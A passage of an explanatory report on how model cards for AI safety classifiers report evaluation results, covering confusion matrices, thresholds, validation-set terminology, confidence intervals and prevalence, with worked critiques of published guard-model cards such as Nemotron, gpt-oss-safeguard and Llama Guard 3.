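# Reporting standards for safety classifier model cards: validation set sizes, confusion matrices and comparisons between versions

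## What are a safety classifier, a model card and a confusion matrix?

A safety classifier is a model that labels text or images as harmful or acceptable under a stated policy. Companies that run chatbots and online platforms use one to screen what users send and what their systems send back. Many developers call it a guard model or a guardrail. Llama Guard from Meta, ShieldGemma from Google and WildGuard from the research institute Ai2 are well-known examples that anyone can download. Each comes with a model card, a document in which the developers state what the model is for, how they evaluated it and what its limits are. Most of the evaluation figures in a model card are percentages, and nearly all of these are calculated from a small table of counts called the confusion matrix.

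### From a score to a decision

Most safety classifiers work in two steps. The model computes a score for an item, usually between 0 and 1, which should be higher the more likely the item is to be harmful. A rule then compares the score with a threshold. *Reflex-Guard* (2026), a design for fast prompt filtering, uses the usual rule, which flags a prompt if its score is at or above the threshold and otherwise lets it through. An operator can change the threshold without retraining the model, which in effect produces a different classifier.

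*BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) describes a guard for Bangla-language chatbots that uses a slightly more complex version of this rule. The guard refuses a prompt if its unsafe score is at least 0.43. If the score is lower but the model gives no label more than 55% probability, the guard holds the prompt for review. It allows the rest. The developers used 348 labelled examples to choose 0.43 as a balance between missed harm and false alarms. They also keep a second setting of 0.35 for operators who want to catch more unsafe prompts.

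Some newer classifiers produce no score. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents a model that reads a written policy and the content, reasons about them and gives a conclusion. In the simplest format that OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends, the output is a single 0 or 1. With no score, there is no threshold to adjust, so an operator who wants fewer false alarms has to reword the policy and test again.

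A classifier can sit at several points in a system. It can check a prompt before the main model answers, check the response before the user sees it, or review stored conversations later. *TRACE* (2026) describes WildGuard as judging the prompt, the response, and whether the response is a refusal. Some companies chain classifiers together. For areas such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI first runs small, fast classifiers to pick out relevant content, then has a slower reasoning model review it, sometimes after the user already has an answer. The classifier's position affects which errors an operator can tolerate, because a false alarm on a live prompt blocks a legitimate user, while one in a stored conversation takes a minute of a reviewer's time.

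### The four counts

Suppose that people have labelled 1,000 items, 100 of them harmful and 900 acceptable. The prevalence, which is the share of harmful items, is then 10%. A classifier scores all 1,000, and at a threshold of 0.5 it flags 80 of the harmful items and 45 of the acceptable ones. (These numbers are invented.) The confusion matrix is the table of the four resulting counts:

| | Harmful | Acceptable | Total |
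|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Passed | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a teaching page for developers, gives the standard names for the cells. The 80 are true positives, the 45 false positives, the 20 false negatives and the 855 true negatives. Google puts the truth in the columns and the prediction in the rows, as in the matrix here. Other writers do the reverse, so it helps to check the headings before copying a number from someone else's matrix.

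All the common metrics are ratios of these cells:

| Metric | Meaning | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall (sensitivity, true positive rate) | share of harmful items that the classifier flags | 80 / 100 | 80% |
| Precision | share of flagged items that are harmful | 80 / 125 | 64% |
| False positive rate | share of acceptable items that the classifier flags | 45 / 900 | 5% |
| Specificity | share of acceptable items that the classifier passes | 855 / 900 | 95% |
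| Accuracy | share of all items that the classifier gets right | (80 + 855) / 1,000 | 93.5% |
| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / (0.64 + 0.80) | 0.711 |

Accuracy is the least trustworthy of these figures, because a program that passes everything would score 90% on this set while catching nothing. Google gives an example in which positives make up 1% of the data and the same program would score 99%. F1 ignores true negatives, so many easy acceptable items cannot inflate it in this way. When precision and recall are far apart, F1 stays close to the lower of the two.

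### What happens when the threshold moves

Raising the threshold can only remove flags. Some of the flags that disappear were false alarms and some were correct, so both kinds of positive fall together, and both kinds of negative rise. Here is the same invented classifier at three settings:

| Threshold | Harmful, flagged | Harmful, passed | Acceptable, flagged | Acceptable, passed | Recall | False positive rate | Precision | Accuracy | F1 |
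|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 92 | 8 | 135 | 765 | 92% | 15% | 40.5% | 85.7% | 0.563 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 45 | 855 | 80% | 5% | 64.0% | 93.5% | 0.711 |
| 0.8 | 60 | 40 | 9 | 891 | 60% | 1% | 87.0% | 95.1% | 0.710 |

A classifier's operating point is its recall and false positive rate at a chosen threshold. Which of the three thresholds is best depends on the measure used. Accuracy is highest at 0.8, and F1 is slightly higher at 0.5 than at the others. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026), a study of formal guarantees for guard classifiers, sets its balanced threshold by the Youden index, which selects the threshold with the highest sum of recall and specificity. Here that would be 0.3. All three measures are reasonable, but the number of harmful items missed ranges from 8 to 40 depending on which one the developer uses. F1 is nearly the same at 0.5 and 0.8, although the higher threshold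 misses twice as many harmful items and raises a fifth as many false alarms.

Many evaluations use a threshold of 0.5. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a safety benchmark for South-East Asian languages and cultures, has evidence that this can be a poor choice. The F1 of ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 8B peaked at a threshold of around 0.1 and fell as the threshold rose, so results at 0.5 understated what both models could do. Changing the threshold had little effect on Gemma 3 27B, a general model without safety fine-tuning, which tended to flag too much at every setting.

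AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores above a randomly chosen acceptable one. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold. According to Google's *Classification*, a perfect model has an AUC of 1 and a coin flip has 0.5. If we join the three operating points in the table above with straight lines, from the corner where the classifier flags nothing to the corner where it flags everything, the area underneath is about 0.93. The invented set contains 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs of one harmful and one acceptable item, so the harmful item scores higher in roughly 84,000 of them. AUC does not depend on any threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing models, but an operator cannot use it to work out how many false alarms a given setting will produce. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026),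 which tests detectors of adversarial prompts, found that the models with the best ranking were not always the best at low false positive rates.

### The examples behind the figures

Each of these numbers depends on both the classifier and the particular set of labelled examples. Developers usually divide their labelled data into three parts. They train the model on the training set, then use the tuning set to make the remaining choices, such as which checkpoint (a saved state of the model during training) to release and where to put the threshold. They use the third part only to compute the figures they report. Machine-learning researchers usually call this third part the test set, and many of their papers use "validation set" for the tuning data instead. In this report, "validation set" means the held-out third part, as is common in medicine, and "tuning set" always means the data used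 for tuning.

The last part is kept separate because any choice made on a set of examples also fits chance features of that set. As an extreme case, *Beyond Red-Teaming* defines a pessimistic threshold, in addition to its balanced one, equal to the lowest score among all the known harmful examples. Recall on those examples is then 100%, however good or bad the model is. The paper rightly limits its guarantee to the observed dataset, since a new harmful example could score lower. Measuring how often that happens requires examples that were not used to set the threshold.

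In machine learning, "validation" normally means tuning a model, but in medicine and in ordinary speech it means checking the finished product. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2020), in *Inconsistency in the use of the term “validation”*, reviewed 201 papers on deep learning for diagnosis from medical images. The word meant tuning in 118 of them, testing in 74, and both in 9. Guidelines differ on how to use the word. Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti (2024), in *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*, discourage it as ambiguous and prefer "tuning" for adjusting the model and "internal testing" or "external testing" for checking it. The *CheckList for EvaluAtion of Radiomics research (CLEAR)*, for studies that extract measurements from medical scans, reserves "validation set" for the tuning data.

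Work on safety classifiers has the same problem. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, the "validation split" is the data the researchers used to pick the threshold, which they then held fixed for the test. A reader who sees "validation results" in a model card therefore cannot tell from the word alone which kind of data produced them. The reader needs a plain statement of whether anyone chose the threshold or the checkpoint on the same examples.

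### Where model cards come from

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, which they presented at a conference on fairness and accountability in January 2019. A model card is a one- or two-page document that reports a trained model's test results under different conditions, like the datasheets that makers of electronic components publish. Mitchell and colleagues argued that developers released models with very little information about performance, so people discovered systematic errors only once the models were in use. For example, commercial face analysis software made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women.

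"Model Cards for Model Reporting" suggests nine sections: model details (including the version and how it differs from earlier ones), intended use, factors that may affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. The paper offers the list as a starting point that developers can adapt.

For classifiers, Mitchell and colleagues recommend reporting all four error rates from the confusion matrix and explaining which ones the developers prioritized and why. On the invented matrix at a threshold of 0.5, the false positive rate is 5%. The false negative rate, the share of harmful items that the classifier passes, is 20 / 100 = 20%, which is 100% minus recall. The false discovery rate, the share of flags that are wrong, is 45 / 125 = 36%. The false omission rate, the share of passed items that are harmful,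 is 20 / 875 = 2.3%. A developer could make the same classifier look good by quoting only the 2.3%, or bad by quoting only the 36%. Mitchell and colleagues argue for listing all four rates because different people care about different errors. For example, those who run a surveillance system want few misses, while those under surveillance may care more about false alarms.

A card should also state the decision threshold and the reason for it, and a digital card would ideally have a slider that shows performance at other thresholds. It should report uncertainty, for instance as confidence intervals. A confidence interval is a range computed from the data by a method that covers the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%. Finally, a card should break the results down by group and by combinations of groups. Mitchell and colleagues point out that intervals are especially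 important for these breakdowns. Each group contains only a fraction of the examples, so its results are less certain.

Their sample card for a smile detector does most of this. It gives the four rates by age and gender with 95% intervals, and it justifies the 0.5 threshold because all four error rates there lie between 0.04 and 0.14. The breakdown shows that the false discovery rate was much higher for older men than for any other group. The other sample card covers two versions of a toxicity classifier, which is similar to today's guard models. The proposal's summary of suggested prompts covers which datasets the developers used, why they chose them and how they prepared them, but it omits the number of examples, which matters for small evaluations.

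Mitchell and colleagues wrote that a model card depends on the integrity of its creators. They thought it unlikely that cards could become standardised enough in the near term to "prevent misleading representations of model results (whether intended or unintended)". They wanted outside audits, adversarial testing and better channels for user feedback alongside the cards.

In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. They found cards for 498, but the contents were much more uneven. Safety sections often consisted of general disclaimers with no evaluation protocol, and a model's popularity had no meaningful association with the depth of its documentation. Liang and colleagues had earlier analysed 32,111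 cards and found that evaluation was among the sections developers were least likely to complete, according to a summary in *ES-Trace* (2026). Neither survey looked at safety classifiers in particular. Their developers may well do better, since reporting evaluations is a large part of such a card's purpose.

Still, a team choosing a classifier, or deciding whether to upgrade to a newer version, often has little information besides the card. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) warns that incomplete documentation can cause adopters serious trouble in setting a model up, and a missing threshold is the kind of omission that would cause it. The team could test the classifier on its own traffic, but that takes a lot of labelling. If 1% of messages are harmful, someone has to read and label about 10,000 of them to collect 100 harmful ones, the number used to calculate the 80%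 recall in the invented table.

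## What do published safety classifier cards report?

Model cards vary widely in how much evaluation they contain. Liang and colleagues' large survey found many cards lacking in evaluation. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) examined ten better cards, five chosen at random from 22 that earlier studies had praised and five from the 30 models trending on the site in early 2025. All ten explained the quality of the data, the process and the results. None explained how the developers would keep checking accuracy after release or described the factors that affect accuracy, although Mitchell and colleagues' original proposal has a section for those factors.

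Puhlfürß and colleagues recorded only whether each kind of information was present, so a card with a single F1 score would count the same as one with a full confusion matrix. Someone choosing a safety classifier needs a finer check, so the table below shows whether each of ten documents reports seven details: the size of the validation set, the number of harmful items in it, the four confusion matrix counts, the threshold, confidence intervals, how people or models made the labels, and a comparison with an earlier version.

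The two newest documents are papers from July 2026. *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) presents a small classifier from the French company Mistral. *Semalith v1.4* (Addagada, 2026) presents one for general harm, financial compliance and prompt injection, which is text that tries to make a chatbot follow an attacker's instructions. *GATE AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026) evaluates a prompt-injection detector on behalf of its vendor, and *Bielik Guard* (Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier for Polish. Three cards come from the chip maker NVIDIA: *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026); its predecessor from March, *Nemotron 3 Content Safety Model*; and *llama-3.1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3 Overview* (2025), which covers an older text-only model. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) accompanies gpt-oss-safeguard. Meta's two classifiers are Prompt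 Guard 2, described in *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M*, and Llama Guard 4, whose card NVIDIA reproduces on its site.

"No" in the table means that the document itself lacks the item. A linked dataset page might still supply it.

| Document | Set size | Harmful items | Four counts | Threshold | Intervals | How labels arose | Earlier version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Shieldstral* | Yes, for 16 benchmarks | Not in main text | Not in main text | 0.5 | Not in main text | Benchmarks' own; models wrote and checked one new set | None shown |
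| Addagada, Semalith v1.4 | Yes | Yes, where all items are harmful | Derivable for those sets | Highest-scoring class | Yes | Benchmarks' own | Yes |
| NVIDIA, Nemotron 3.5 | Partly | No | No | Outputs a label | No | "Hybrid" | No figures |
| Goehausen and Sousa, Gate AI | Yes | Derivable | Derivable | A rule for one, 0.5 for the other | Yes, mostly in charts | Benchmarks' own | No |
| Wróbel and colleagues, Bielik Guard | Yes | Shares by category | No | 0.5 | No | In detail | Yes |
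| NVIDIA, Nemotron 3 | Partly | No | No | Outputs a label | No | "Hybrid" | No figures |
| OpenAI, gpt-oss-safeguard | No | No | No | Outputs a label | No | No | Base models only |
| NVIDIA, Safety Guard v3 | Percentages only | No | No | Outputs a label | No | "Hybrid" | No |
| NVIDIA, copy of Llama Guard 4 card | No | No | No | Outputs a label | No | No | Yes |
| Meta, Prompt Guard 2 | No | No | No | 1% false positive rate, no score | No | No | Yes |

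None of the main results tables in these documents includes all four confusion matrix counts. Goehausen and Sousa found a similar gap when they collected published results for competing detectors. They found F1 and recall most often and the false positive rate least often.

### Sizes and counts

In the two recent Nemotron cards, the test data described does not match the results reported. NVIDIA puts the test set for version 3.5 at "about 6k samples" from internal, synthetic and existing NVIDIA data, but the results tables omit that set and cover outside benchmarks, mostly without sizes. Only three rows have both a size and a result. All three are for general image-understanding benchmarks, which NVIDIA assumes contain nothing harmful and uses to estimate the false positive rate. The rates were 3% on 10,500 items, 6% on 5,188 and 0.1% on 3,088, or roughly 315, 311 and 3 false positives.

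Developers use different portions of the same public benchmark, so its name alone doesn't show how many items they tested. *Shieldstral* uses 2,853 items from ToxicChat, a set of real user messages to a chatbot, while Addagada's evaluation uses 4,793. One of these two evaluations uses 100 items from SimpleSafetyTests and the other uses 50. Addagada's evaluation uses 352 items from AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, while Goehausen and Sousa's uses 520.

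The number of harmful items, on which recall depends, is even harder to find. Wróbel and colleagues come closest to stating it for a mixed set. They give each harm category's share of their data and state that the 4,590 test texts have the same distribution. Crime makes up 4.52% of the data, so their results for crime are based on about 207 texts.

For other documents, a reader can sometimes work out the share of harmful items from the reported scores. For Nemotron 3.5, NVIDIA reports an accuracy of 0.55 and an F1 of 0.71 on MM-SafetyBench, a set of image and text prompts. The two figures fit a set in which every item is harmful. On such a set, precision is always 100%, accuracy equals recall, and F1 is 2 × 0.55 / (1 + 0.55) = 0.71. If that is right, the classifier missed 45% of the harmful prompts, which is more than a reader might expect from an F1 of 0.71. Calvi and colleagues report that,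 before safety training, their base model flagged nothing on a tuning set and still scored 37.8% accuracy, so 37.8% of that set is acceptable and 62.2% is harmful.

The Safety Guard v3 card is the least detailed in the table. NVIDIA describes the data split as 90% training, 6% testing and 4% evaluation, without giving the total size. It lists five scores between 66.97 and 95.36 but does not name the metric.

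### Thresholds and modes

Half of the classifiers in the table output a label directly, so they have no threshold to report. For the others, a threshold is usually easy to state. *Shieldstral* reports a threshold of 0.5, as do Wróbel and colleagues.

Meta reports Prompt Guard 2's recall at a false positive rate of 1%. That rate is sensible for a live filter, but the card does not give the score threshold that produces it. The example code on the same card picks whichever of the two labels scores higher, which is equivalent to a threshold of 0.5. A developer who copies the code therefore has no reason to expect the recall in the results table.

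Qwen3Guard has no threshold, but its strict and loose modes work like one. It sorts content into safe, controversial and unsafe. Controversial content counts as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives F1 for both modes on seven sets of English prompts, then averages the better score from each set. For the 8-billion-parameter model, that average is 90.0, compared with 87.0 for a rival, PolyGuard-Qwen.

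The printed scores also allow an average for each mode separately:

| Model and mode | Average F1 over seven sets |
|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict on every set | 86.2 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose on every set | 86.3 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen 7B | 87.0 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, better mode on each set | 90.0 |

In either fixed mode, Qwen3Guard scores slightly below PolyGuard-Qwen. The Qwen Team discloses the method in a note under the table, and it is defensible because each benchmark follows a stricter or looser policy. But an operator has to pick a mode before seeing the traffic, and neither mode alone scored 90.0. Calvi and colleagues, who include Qwen3Guard as a baseline, average its two modes instead.

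### Labels and earlier versions

The documents differ most in the information they give about labels. All three NVIDIA cards describe the test data labelling as "Hybrid: Automated, Human, Synthetic", without giving proportions. OpenAI compares its models with "golden set labels" but does not explain who made them. Wróbel and colleagues report that more than 1,500 volunteers took part, that each text received seven or eight ratings on average, and that a text counts as harmful in a category if at least 60% of its raters put it there.

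Wróbel and colleagues leave out agreement statistics because they think such figures assume that every text has one correct label. By contrast, Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues at IBM (2024) had three people label each sample independently and published the agreement for each category in *Granite Guardian*. It ranged from 0.67 for jailbreaking in responses to 0.89 for unethical behaviour in prompts. These figures describe training data, but users can still see from them which categories people find hard to judge.

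Five of the ten documents have no figures for any earlier model, and OpenAI compares gpt-oss-safeguard only with the models it built on and with other models of its own. For Nemotron, readers can compare the March and June cards. F1 on the prompts of XSTest, which tests for exaggerated caution, rose from 0.77 to 0.85. On MM-SafetyBench it fell from 0.73 to 0.71, and the false positive rate on the largest of the three harmless sets rose from 2.3% to 3%. The weakest result in March was an F1 of 0.38 on a benchmark called RTVLM, which does not appear in the June card. NVIDIA may have had good reasons to drop it, but someone who reads only the June card would not know that it had been dropped.

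At least one published comparison between versions includes a decline. Ollama (2026), a service for running open models, lists IBM's Granite Guardian 4.1 beside version 3.3 on the model's page. Aggregate safety F1 fell from 0.81 to 0.79, with gains on other tasks.

### gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI published its technical report on 29 October 2025, together with two models of different sizes. Only two of the ten tables measure how well the models classify content. The other eight test them as chatbots, for instance on general knowledge or resistance to jailbreaks. OpenAI does not recommend using the models that way, but it wanted to know what would happen if someone did. These are all the classification results:

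| Model | Multi-policy accuracy (internal set) | F1, 2022 moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner (internal to OpenAI) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

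For the internal test, OpenAI gave each model several policies at once and counted an item as correct only if the model's labels matched the reference labels under every policy. This is much stricter than ordinary accuracy, by an amount that depends on the number of policies, which OpenAI does not give. If a model's errors under different policies were independent, an overall score of 46.3% would mean that each single judgement is right about 86% of the time with five policies (0.857^5 ≈ 0.46), about 93% with ten and about 96% with twenty. The score also does not distinguish misses from false alarms, because either one makes an item incorrect.

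The report does not give the size of the internal set either. OpenAI calls it "especially surprising" that the gpt-oss-safeguard models beat the much larger gpt-5-thinking. The 20b model's margin is 0.4 percentage points, which would be 4 items in a set of 1,000 or 40 in a set of 10,000, and OpenAI gives no confidence interval.

OpenAI reports only F1 for the two public sets. An F1 of 82.9% could mean that precision and recall are both 82.9%, that recall is 95% and precision 73.5%, or the reverse, and classifiers with these different scores would behave very differently in use. OpenAI also doesn't state the reasoning effort it used for these tables. Users can set the effort to low, medium or high, and because the model has no threshold, this is one of the few settings that might change its decisions.

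OpenAI's report mentions statistical uncertainty only once, when it describes gpt-oss-safeguard's 0.1-point lead over Safety Reasoner on the 2022 set as "not statistically significant", meaning that chance in the selection of items could easily have produced it. The report does not name the test. The remark is welcome but somewhat arbitrary, since the report doesn't comment on the significance of the 0.4-point lead over gpt-5-thinking. To its credit, OpenAI includes comparisons in which the new models score lower, and says plainly that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform them.

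### Reports with intervals

Goehausen and Sousa tested their detector, Gate, on 12,111 items from 16 public benchmarks. For cross-validation, they split the data into five parts and scored each part with a model trained on the other four. They used a single threshold for all 16 benchmarks, chosen to give the highest F1 with a false positive rate of at most 1%.

Goehausen and Sousa compute confidence intervals with a stratified bootstrap. They draw a new sample from the scored items, with replacement, and recompute the metric. They repeat this 10,000 times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. "Stratified" means that each new sample has the same number of harmful and acceptable items from each benchmark as the original, so a small group cannot be left out by chance. They also flag any dataset with fewer than 200 items, which applies only to a set of 125 indirect prompt injections.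 Where a competitor's published score lies inside Gate's interval, they call the comparison "within noise" and do not claim that Gate did better.

The report does not print the four counts, but it contains enough to reconstruct them. Goehausen and Sousa mention that a detector which flags everything would have an F1 of 84.44% on their data. For such a detector F1 equals 2p / (1 + p), where p is the prevalence, so p is 0.8444 / (2 − 0.8444), or 73.1%. That makes about 8,850 harmful items and 3,260 acceptable ones. The published rates then give the rest:

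| Gate's threshold | Harmful, flagged | Harmful, passed | Acceptable, flagged | Acceptable, passed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 1% false positives | 8,440 | 410 | 33 | 3,230 | 97.4% |
| 0.5 | 8,750 | 100 | 137 | 3,120 | 98.7% |

The 84.44% shows that readers should credit little of an F1 of 97.4% to the detector on data with such a high proportion of attacks.

The intervals are harder to find than the method section suggests, since most appear only in charts and the headline table gives only point values. One table does print intervals, for a benchmark of 400 items, but they are probably too narrow. To match competitors tested on 380 items, Goehausen and Sousa drew subsamples of 380 from their 400 and obtained an interval of 0.837 to 0.854 around an F1 of 0.845. If they drew without replacement, as the narrow width suggests, any two subsamples were almost identical, which shrinks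 the interval to about √(20/400), or 0.22, of its proper width. Correcting for this gives roughly 0.81 to 0.88. Unlike the printed interval, that range would just include the 0.809 scored by Lakera Guard, a commercial competitor.

Addagada has the most convenient layout of the ten documents. It lists the number of items, a 95% interval and the previous version's result for each of 22 benchmarks, and marks the two sets with fewer than 100 items as "directional only". For example, Semalith raised no false alarms on 208 acceptable prompts, and the interval for its false alarm rate extends to 1.8%.

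Addagada uses the Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions, which works well for recall and false positive rates. In the table, Addagada also applies it to F1, which is not a proportion of all items. The F1 interval for ToxicChat, 0.524 to 0.552, is what the formula gives if 0.538 is treated as a proportion of 4,793 messages. F1 leaves out acceptable messages that the classifier passed, so it is based on fewer messages and its interval should be wider.

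Arrows in the same table mark where version 1.4 improved on version 1.3 and where it got worse. Recall on the standard part of HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, rose from 0.853 to 0.874 and has an upward arrow. That part has 191 prompts, so the improvement is four prompts, and the table gives an interval of 0.820 to 0.914 for version 1.4's recall.

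## Why publish the confusion matrix and not only precision, recall and F1?

A reader who has the four counts in the confusion matrix can work out precision, recall and F1 in seconds. Recovering the counts from these ratios takes algebra, and is impossible for some combinations of ratios. Developers who leave the counts out of a card could still argue that the ratios already summarise the matrix and are easier to read.

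### What readers can do with the counts

The invented classifier from the first section caught 80 of 100 harmful items and flagged 45 of 900 acceptable ones. Suppose its developers also test it on 50 jailbreaks and 50 acceptable prompts, where it catches 20 and flags 5. A reader who has both matrices can add them cell by cell:

| | Harmful, flagged | Harmful, passed | Acceptable, flagged | Acceptable, passed | Recall | Precision | F1 |
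|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 80 | 20 | 45 | 855 | 80% | 64% | 0.711 |
| Second set | 20 | 30 | 5 | 45 | 40% | 80% | 0.533 |
| Average of the two results | | | | | 60% | 72% | 0.622 |
| Pooled counts | 100 | 50 | 50 | 900 | 66.7% | 66.7% | 0.667 |

Without the counts, readers can only take a simple average of the two sets' scores, and in the average recall each jailbreak counts twice as much as a harmful item from the first set. Publishing the counts lets readers pool the two sets instead, though pooling isn't always better and makes little sense if the sets follow different policies. The counts also provide the denominators needed to calculate confidence intervals.

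Publishing the confusion matrix also makes mistakes easier to find. In *The Prevalence of Errors in Machine Learning Experiments*, Shepperd, Guo and colleagues (2019) tried to rebuild the confusion matrices behind 2,456 results from 49 papers on predicting software defects. They found 262 results that were inconsistent internally or with other figures in the same paper, and about 30% came with too little information to check. The error rate may be different for safety classifiers, but readers can only find out if the published figures can be checked.

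### Recovering a hidden prevalence

Sometimes three ratios are enough to work out how many of the items were harmful. Write P for precision, R for recall, FPR for the false positive rate and h for the unknown prevalence. Out of all the items, the classifier correctly flags a share R × h and wrongly flags a share FPR × (1 − h). The number of correct flags per false alarm is P / (1 − P), so

P / (1 − P) = (R × h) / (FPR × (1 − h))

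and, after rearranging,

h / (1 − h) = (FPR × P) / (R × (1 − P)).

The left side is the odds of harm, meaning the number of harmful items per acceptable one.

Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B*, a model card from 2024, is a good historical example. Its main table gives F1, the false positive rate and the area under the precision-recall curve, which do not reveal the prevalence. Precision and recall appear only further down, where Meta compares the model with a compressed, 8-bit copy. For English responses, precision is 0.947, recall 0.931 and the false positive rate 0.040:

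odds = (0.040 × 0.947) / (0.931 × 0.053) = 0.0379 / 0.0493 = 0.768

prevalence = 0.768 / 1.768 = 43.4%

So about 43% of the test items were harmful. Presumably both copies of the model classified the same items, so their figures should imply the same prevalence. They do, to within half a percentage point, on all six test sets:

| Test set | Precision | Recall | False positive rate | Implied prevalence | Implied by the 8-bit copy |
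|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts, English | 0.952 | 0.943 | 0.057 | 54.5% | 54.1% |
| Prompts, multilingual | 0.901 | 0.899 | 0.054 | 35.3% | 35.5% |
| Prompts, tool use | 0.884 | 0.958 | 0.126 | 50.1% | 50.0% |
| Responses, English | 0.947 | 0.931 | 0.040 | 43.4% | 43.6% |
| Responses, multilingual | 0.929 | 0.805 | 0.033 | 34.9% | 34.8% |
| Responses, tool use | 0.774 | 0.884 | 0.176 | 40.5% | 40.7% |

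In *meval*, a paper on software for analysing medical models, Sutariya and Petersen (2025) warn that F1 and precision-recall curves depend on prevalence and are not comparable between samples where it differs. For example, Llama Guard 3 has a higher F1 on English prompts (0.947) than on English responses (0.939). If the prompts had the same 43.4% prevalence as the responses, their F1 would be 0.935, which is lower than the F1 on responses.

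Knowing the prevalence also lets readers calculate precision and recall for other rows. The card gives Llama Guard 2 an F1 of 0.877 and a false positive rate of 0.081 on the English responses. At 43.4% prevalence, those two figures imply a recall of about 86% and a precision of about 89%.

The method gives only proportions because Meta doesn't state the size of any set, and the same ratios could come from 500 items or 50,000. It is also sensitive to rounding. Meta's three-decimal figures put the prevalence for English responses between 42.9% and 44.0%, but rounding them to 0.95, 0.93 and 0.04 would have widened that range to between 39% and 51%. If a classifier raises no false alarms, the formula becomes zero divided by zero and can't be used.

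Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, show the same effect on counts. For a set of 100 positive and 900 negative items, nine matrices fit an accuracy of 0.89, a recall of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90. When the metrics are reported to four decimals, only one matrix fits. In their checklist, they ask authors to publish the matrix or a file of predictions, either of which makes it unnecessary to reconstruct the counts.

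### Precision in real traffic

Few operators will see traffic in which 43% of responses are harmful. If recall and the false positive rate stay the same, the formula gives the precision at any other prevalence:

P = (R × h) / (R × h + FPR × (1 − h))

At a prevalence of 1%, this is 0.00931 / (0.00931 + 0.0396) = 19%. The table gives the results per million responses:

| Prevalence | Harmful, flagged | Harmful, passed | Acceptable, flagged | Precision |
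|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43.4% (test set) | 404,000 | 30,000 | 22,600 | 94.7% |
| 10% | 93,100 | 6,900 | 36,000 | 72.1% |
| 1% | 9,310 | 690 | 39,600 | 19.0% |
| 0.1% | 931 | 69 | 39,960 | 2.3% |

When 0.1% of responses are harmful, a team that reviews every flag would read about 44 flagged responses to find one harmful one. The classifier is unchanged, but harmful responses are now rarer, so most flags are false alarms from the much larger number of acceptable responses.

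A change in prevalence can also change which of two classifiers looks better. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), which evaluates detectors of AI-generated images, reversed its practical interpretation of its main results after calculating precision at 1% prevalence. A single detector had a precision of 0.565, while a combination of several had 0.128 because its false positive rate was 9.4 times as high. Some evaluations therefore now report precision at a stated prevalence. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for predicting unethical behaviour by language models, uses 8%, the closest figure it has for how common such behaviour is.

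All of this assumes that both rates are the same in real traffic as in the test set. They would be if traffic differed from the test set only in its proportion of harmful items, but the harmful items themselves can also differ, and so can the acceptable ones.

The acceptable items are often the bigger problem, because developers tend to test on difficult ones. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reports on a detector that flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions but 38.7% of deliberately difficult ones. With 2% of sessions under attack, its precision was 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all were difficult. Llama Guard 3's real false positive rate might be much lower than 4% if everyday responses are easier than Meta's test items. If it were 0.4%, precision at 1% prevalence would be 70% instead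 of 19%.

The false positive rate can also be higher on other data than on the validation set. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained a prompt-injection detector that scored an F1 above 0.98 on held-out data but flagged about a third of the harmless security-related prompts they took from public sources. They chose those prompts to provoke false alarms, so the result doesn't estimate the rate for ordinary traffic, but a company that sells security software might receive many like them. Recall can also vary between settings. Another of their detectors caught nearly all attacks in most settings but only 43.5% of those in the computer code domain.

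The card's figures therefore imply 19% for traffic like the test set, but an operator's own rate could be several times higher or lower. The 19% is still a better guide than the card's 94.7%, which applies only where 43% of responses are harmful.

### What F1 leaves out

Here are two more invented classifiers, tested on the same 100 harmful and 900 acceptable items:

| | Harmful, flagged | Harmful, passed | Acceptable, flagged | Acceptable, passed | Recall | Precision | F1 |
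|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 70 | 30 | 5 | 895 | 70% | 93.3% | 0.800 |
| Classifier B | 96 | 4 | 44 | 856 | 96% | 68.6% | 0.800 |

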